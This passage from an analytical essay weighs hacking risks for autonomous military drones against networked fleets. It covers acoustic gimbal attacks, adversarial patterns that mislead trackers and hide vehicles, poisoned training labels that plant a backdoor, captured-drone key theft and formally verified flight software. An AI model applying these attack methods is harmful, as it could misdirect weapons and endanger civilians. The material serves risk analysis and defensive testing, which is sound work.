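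Recognition takes far longer to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the software flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 2,100, testers would have to run it on about 6,300 different civilian vehicles without a false alarm. They could do this safely by flying unarmed drones over ordinary roads and checking what the software would have attacked. With people on foot, the difficulty is knowing whether the software has classified them correctly. Actors can play surrendering soldiers and farmers carrying tools, but only in ways the testers thought of.

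## Whether onboard autonomy reduces the risk of hacking

An enemy cannot forge or steal commands during a mission if the robot has no control link, which is an advantage over a fleet that takes its orders from one server. But the enemy can still try to corrupt the information that the robot's computer takes in from cameras, motion sensors, memory cards and often other robots.

| Way in | When the enemy uses it | Does removing the control link close it? |
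|---|---|---|
| Forged or stolen commands | During the mission | Yes |
| Deceived sensors | During the mission | No |
| False messages from another robot | During the mission | Only if the robots stop communicating with one another too |
| Altered training data, parts or updates | Before launch | No |
| Software copied from a captured robot | Before later missions | No |

Hall (2017), an analyst for the US Joint Staff, warned in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that a cyber-attack could disable an autonomous weapon or, in the worst case, take control of it. Hall thought machines were easier to deceive than people because they lack the common sense to notice faulty data. A pilot whose instruments show open sea while wheat fields pass below will suspect the instruments. A drone can catch the error only if a programmer has made it check its instruments against the terrain below.

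### Deceiving the sensors

Several recent experiments attack the software that keeps a camera on its target. Terminal guidance needs such software too. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington et al., 2026) uses sound for the attack. A drone's camera often sits in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses motion sensors to hold the picture steady. Certain sounds make the sensors register movement that isn't happening. The motors correct for this false movement, which makes the picture drift. Because the tracker is built to find the target near its last position, it may then settle on something else.

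In simulations with two commercial gimbals and five tracking programs, the attack made the tracker switch to the wrong object in 75.0 percent of trials and lose its target in another 18.6 percent. It succeeded in 95.5 percent of real-world tests, some on a commercial drone in flight. However, the most reliable version needs a sound source fixed to the drone, so an attacker must first get access to the drone. Li and colleagues also assumed that only two possible targets were in view and that the attacker could follow the positions of the targets and the drone throughout. The experiment shows that an attacker can divert a tracker without radio, but it does not show that soldiers could do so when a drone is diving at them.

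In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a patterned umbrella to lure drones that follow a person. Such a drone typically maintains its distance by keeping the box its tracking software draws around the person at a constant size. The pattern makes the software draw a smaller box, so the drone flies closer, until it crashes or somebody can catch it in a net. The umbrella worked every time on a drone the researchers had built, whose tracking software they knew completely. It also worked on three commercial models whose software they did not fully know. This could help someone capture a surveillance drone, but a soldier would not want to bring an attack drone closer.

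An army is more likely to want to hide a vehicle from aerial detection. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed printed patterns to lower a detector's confidence score for the presence of a vehicle. In digital images, strips around the vehicle worked best, cutting the score by 85.51 percent on average. Outdoors, a pattern on the roof worked better than the strips, cutting the score by about 66 to 80 percent. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. An army would rarely know that much about an enemy's software unless it had captured a copy.

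Soldiers have long used paint and dummy tanks to deceive each other, and people fall for both. Patterns that fool a detector are different because one that defeats a single copy of the detector will probably defeat every other copy. A person who sees the picture, however, will probably still recognise a truck with an odd sheet on its roof. A robot without a link that lets an operator check the picture therefore lacks a defence against this kind of attack.

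### Tampering before launch

Recognition software learns from labelled pictures, so someone who can alter the pictures can alter what it learns. If an enemy adds images in which vehicles with a particular marking are labelled "civilian", the software may learn to ignore any vehicle with that marking. It could still do well in ordinary tests, because none of the test pictures contain the marking. Ukraine's collection of battlefield images has 5 million frames. If one in a thousand were false, those 5,000 frames would be too few to stand out unless somebody were looking for them. The danger to military drones is inferred from how such software learns rather than from a known attack.

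A more familiar way to hack a robot is through its parts and software updates. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists supply-chain infiltration among the ways an autonomous weapon can fail. A camera or radio module could arrive from the factory with malicious software already on it. Autonomous robots may be more exposed to bad updates than hand-flown ones, since developers keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its camouflage. Even a drone that never uses its radio in flight may receive new software every week on the ground.

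A robot with no link can't receive software fixes during a mission. If engineers discover a serious flaw an hour after launch, they can fix the robots still at the base, but those already in the air will have the flaw until their mission ends.

### Captured robots and false messages in a swarm

Armies lose drones over enemy territory every day. An enemy who captures one can examine its radio and explosive, and if the drone picks targets with onboard software instead of relying on a pilot, the enemy may recover that software too. Investigators found unencrypted recognition software in the wreckage of a drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

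Encrypting the software would have made their work harder. But a drone has to decrypt its software to run it, so either the key is on board or somebody has to supply it before each flight. An enemy may not need the software. Li and colleagues learned how their target's gimbal responded to sound by testing an identical one, and anyone can buy a commercial drone to test.

A captured robot may also contain the keys it uses to sign messages to the rest of its group. If all the robots share one key, the enemy can imitate any of them. With separate keys, the enemy can imitate only the captured robot, and only until someone tells the others to ignore it. That is difficult if the group has no outside link.

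Designers can also make a swarm tolerate a drone that sends false data. Suppose ten drones each estimate the position of a target, and one reports a place 10 kilometres away. That report moves the average of the estimates by 1 kilometre but hardly changes the median, the middle value, so the swarm can limit the error by using the median.

Agreement is harder when a hacked drone can send conflicting messages to its neighbours, a problem that Lamport and colleagues studied. To detect this, the drones have to compare the messages they received. If each of 100 drones sends one message to every other, a single round takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 messages, and the methods need several rounds. Jamming makes it hard to exchange that many messages. All such methods also depend on most of the swarm working correctly, and a flaw in software that every drone runs can make them all faulty at once.

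### Identical robots failing together

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause defeats many systems that seemed independent. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes this risk central to its case for caution about autonomous weapons. If one weapon has a software flaw, every other weapon of that type probably has it too, so Scharre argued that a military should consider the damage all of them could do together rather than the damage from just one.

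Such a failure can happen without an enemy attack. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The crossing was foreseeable, but nobody had tested how the software would handle it.

People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake in the same way. That is true when they have different information, but less so when they all look at the same faulty display and have learned to trust it. A human check protects a fleet from a shared software flaw only if the operators have some information that doesn't come from that software.

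The earlier comparison between one server and 100 separately controlled drones assumed that the drones would fail independently. A shared flaw removes that protection. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet of 1,000 robots faces a 2 percent chance of losing its central network to an enemy, or a 2 percent chance for each robot separately, or a 2 percent chance that all the robots share a flaw the enemy can use. In each case the average loss is

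1,000 × 0.02 = 20 robots.

The risk of a disaster is very different.

| What can fail | Average loss | Chance of losing no robots | Chance of losing at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central network | 20 | 98% | 2% |
| Each robot independently | 20 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| A flaw shared by all the robots | 20 | 98% | 2% |
| Four software versions on 250 robots each, failing independently | 20 | 92% | 0.2% |

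If the robots fail independently, the army would lose more than 40 of them in about one in 50,000 attacks. Decentralising the fleet brings that benefit only if the failures are independent. It gains the army nothing if the robots share a flaw that is as likely as a break-in at the server.

However, an army with 1,000 independent robots will almost certainly lose a few to hacking, while one with a central network usually loses none. If the enemy only disables the robots, most commanders would accept a steady loss of 20 to avoid a 2 percent chance of disaster. The choice is much less obvious if each hacked robot might attack a hospital.

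The last row of the table shows that dividing the fleet among four versions of the software cuts the chance of losing at least half of it from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. The chance of losing at least a quarter rises from 2 percent to about 8 percent, because any of the four could fail. The army also has to train, test and update all four. Versions from different makers may interact in ways nobody foresaw, and UNIDIR warns that adding backups to a complex system can itself cause accidents.

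Versions with different names may not be independent either. The variety among Ukraine's more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision may give it some accidental protection, but several could well use the same chip, free vision software or training images. An army needs a list of what its products have in common to know how varied its fleet is.

### The dilemma of recall

The harm from a failure also depends on how long the failure lasts. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, speed and range, and on how long the correction takes.

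He compares two weapons that home in on radars. HARM, an American missile that a crew fires at a particular radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. Israel's Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both misidentify friendly radars as hostile, the Harpy would have far more time to find one. Each weapon can hit only one target, though, and a crew that noticed the mistake could stop launching more. A reusable drone with several missiles and the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

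A link that could let someone stop a drone might also let an enemy take it over. UNIDIR describes a related conflict, in which a commander who wants surprise may prefer radio silence even though it would prevent an operator from watching a weapon and shutting it down.

Another invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that one drone in 100 develops a fault and attacks wrong targets. Without a link it hits three before its ammunition runs out, while with a link an operator stops it after one. But the link also gives an enemy a 0.5 percent chance of taking over each drone and making it hit three wrong targets. For every 100 drones, the expected number of wrong strikes is

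1 × 3 = 3 without a link, and

1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 with one.

The link is worth having, though not by much. If jamming blocks the recall half the time, the faulty drone hits two wrong targets on average, the total with a link rises to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the army would do better without it. Whether to keep the link therefore depends on how often a recall gets through and how hard the link is to break into, and both vary from one battlefield to another.

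Scharre thinks it is usually better to keep the communications link. Cutting it closes one way in for hackers, he argues, but malware can still arrive during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, and the army loses its chance to retake control. He says choosing full autonomy for fear of hackers "would be a strange choice", because a break-in would be somewhat less likely but could do much more harm. His argument is strongest for long-range drones with several weapons, since retaking control matters less for a small drone that flies for ten minutes and carries one explosive charge.

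Designers can avoid part of this dilemma by limiting what the link can do. A robot could carry a receiver that accepts only one signed command: stop attacking and go home. An enemy who stole the key could recall the fleet but couldn't turn it on its owners. The robot wouldn't have to transmit, so it wouldn't give away its position. But the operator would have to learn from another source that the robot had gone wrong.

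The risk also depends on what a robot is set to do when it loses its communications link. Scharre distinguishes three settings: a fail-safe robot attacks only targets that people have already authorised, a fail-dangerous one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a fail-deadly one may go on to attack new targets. An enemy who knows how to deceive a fail-deadly robot's sensors has a reason to jam its link first, because jamming cuts off the person who might notice the deception.

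### Mathematically verified flight software

The best evidence that engineers can keep intruders out comes from aircraft that kept their communication links. In HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme, professional hackers first spent six weeks with each vehicle and its source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and flew it themselves. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an attack in which hackers got in through the camera and overwrote the encryption keys that protected the command link. The encryption didn't help because software in one part of the drone could reach everything else.

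The engineers then rebuilt the software with formal methods. They wrote down exactly what a critical program must and must not do, and a computer checked a mathematical proof that the code complied. The main component was seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs in separate compartments. It is proven to prevent a program in one compartment from altering another's memory without permission, even if an intruder controls that program.

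The hackers tried for another six weeks to break into the quadcopter and failed. The researchers then gave them full control of the compartment that ran the camera software. The hackers wrecked that software but couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Gernot (2021) wrote on the seL4 project's mailing list that hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed on 6 August 2021. However, a public challenge is a weaker test than six weeks with the source code.

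Boeing's engineers applied the same methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter. In 2013 the testers could have crashed the original version or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew itself near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack disabled some subsystems, but the pilot never had to take over.

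DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) says the agency has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It also says a proof that software does only what it should "implies someone cannot hack it". That claim is too strong, because a proof guarantees only what follows from its assumptions. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and point out that jamming can still keep commands from arriving. They also describe CompCert, a program that translates source code into machine code and has a correctness proof. Other researchers still found bugs in a part the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware.

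The labor required also limits formal verification. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took 11 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take 1,100 person-years. DARPA says newer tools have made the work easier, but engineers still do best to verify the parts that protect the rest of the system and isolate everything else.

The camera is the hardest problem for autonomous weapons. On the Little Bird, an intruder in the camera compartment could only send false data to the mission computer, which checked the data before using it. But if a drone chooses targets from its camera images, an enemy may need only a convincing false image to misdirect it. The drone would then fly to the wrong target even though its flight software worked exactly as its designers had proved it would.

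Engineers can't simply extend the proof to target recognition. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how a machine-learning system would behave. Researchers have since proved narrow properties of some networks, such as that very small changes to a given picture won't change how the network classifies it. A complete proof would need an exact mathematical description, which nobody has, of what a tank looks like from every angle, in every light and under every kind of net.

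Time and area limits have a similar weakness. HACMS included verified software that kept an aircraft inside a set boundary even when a maintenance worker loaded malware or a camera module arrived with malware installed. But such software relies on the position it receives. If spoofing shifts that position by 2 kilometres, the boundary shifts by the same distance unless another sensor reveals the error. A time limit is harder to defeat because the robot can use its own clock, and hackers cannot extend the limit set by its battery. These limits partly replace a recall order for a robot that has no communications link.

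HACMS therefore weakens the security argument for cutting the link. If a connected helicopter can resist skilled attackers who have its source code, an army worried about hackers could secure its robots instead of disconnecting them. But that helicopter was a research project that relied on some of the world's best specialists, and many cheap attack drones are far less protected.

### A side-by-side test

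Nobody has published a test in which the same team attacks comparable networked and autonomous fleets. The Pentagon could run one with about 40 robots that differ only in how people control them. In one version, a server would assign every task. In another, the robots would work alone but accept a signed order to stop, and in a third, they would have no link after launch. All the weapons would be simulated.

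The hostile team would have the same time and budget for each version. It would also receive one captured robot, a chance to alter one part or update, and materials for deceiving the cameras. Without those, the robots with no link would look safer than they are. The organisers would count the robots that stopped working, the robots that attacked the wrong targets, and the wrong attacks made before anyone could stop them. They would run each version twice, once with the same software on every robot and once with a mixture of software.

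Rare disasters would be the hardest to measure. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an event that happens in 2 percent of attacks, the organisers would need about 150 separate attacks, each against a fleet prepared from scratch. Measuring how far an attack spreads would be more practical. Whenever the team defeated one robot, it would try the same method on ten others. If the method worked on nine of them, the failures would clearly not be independent, and removing the server would have done little to protect the fleet. If it worked on one or none, decentralising would have provided much of the safety its supporters expect.
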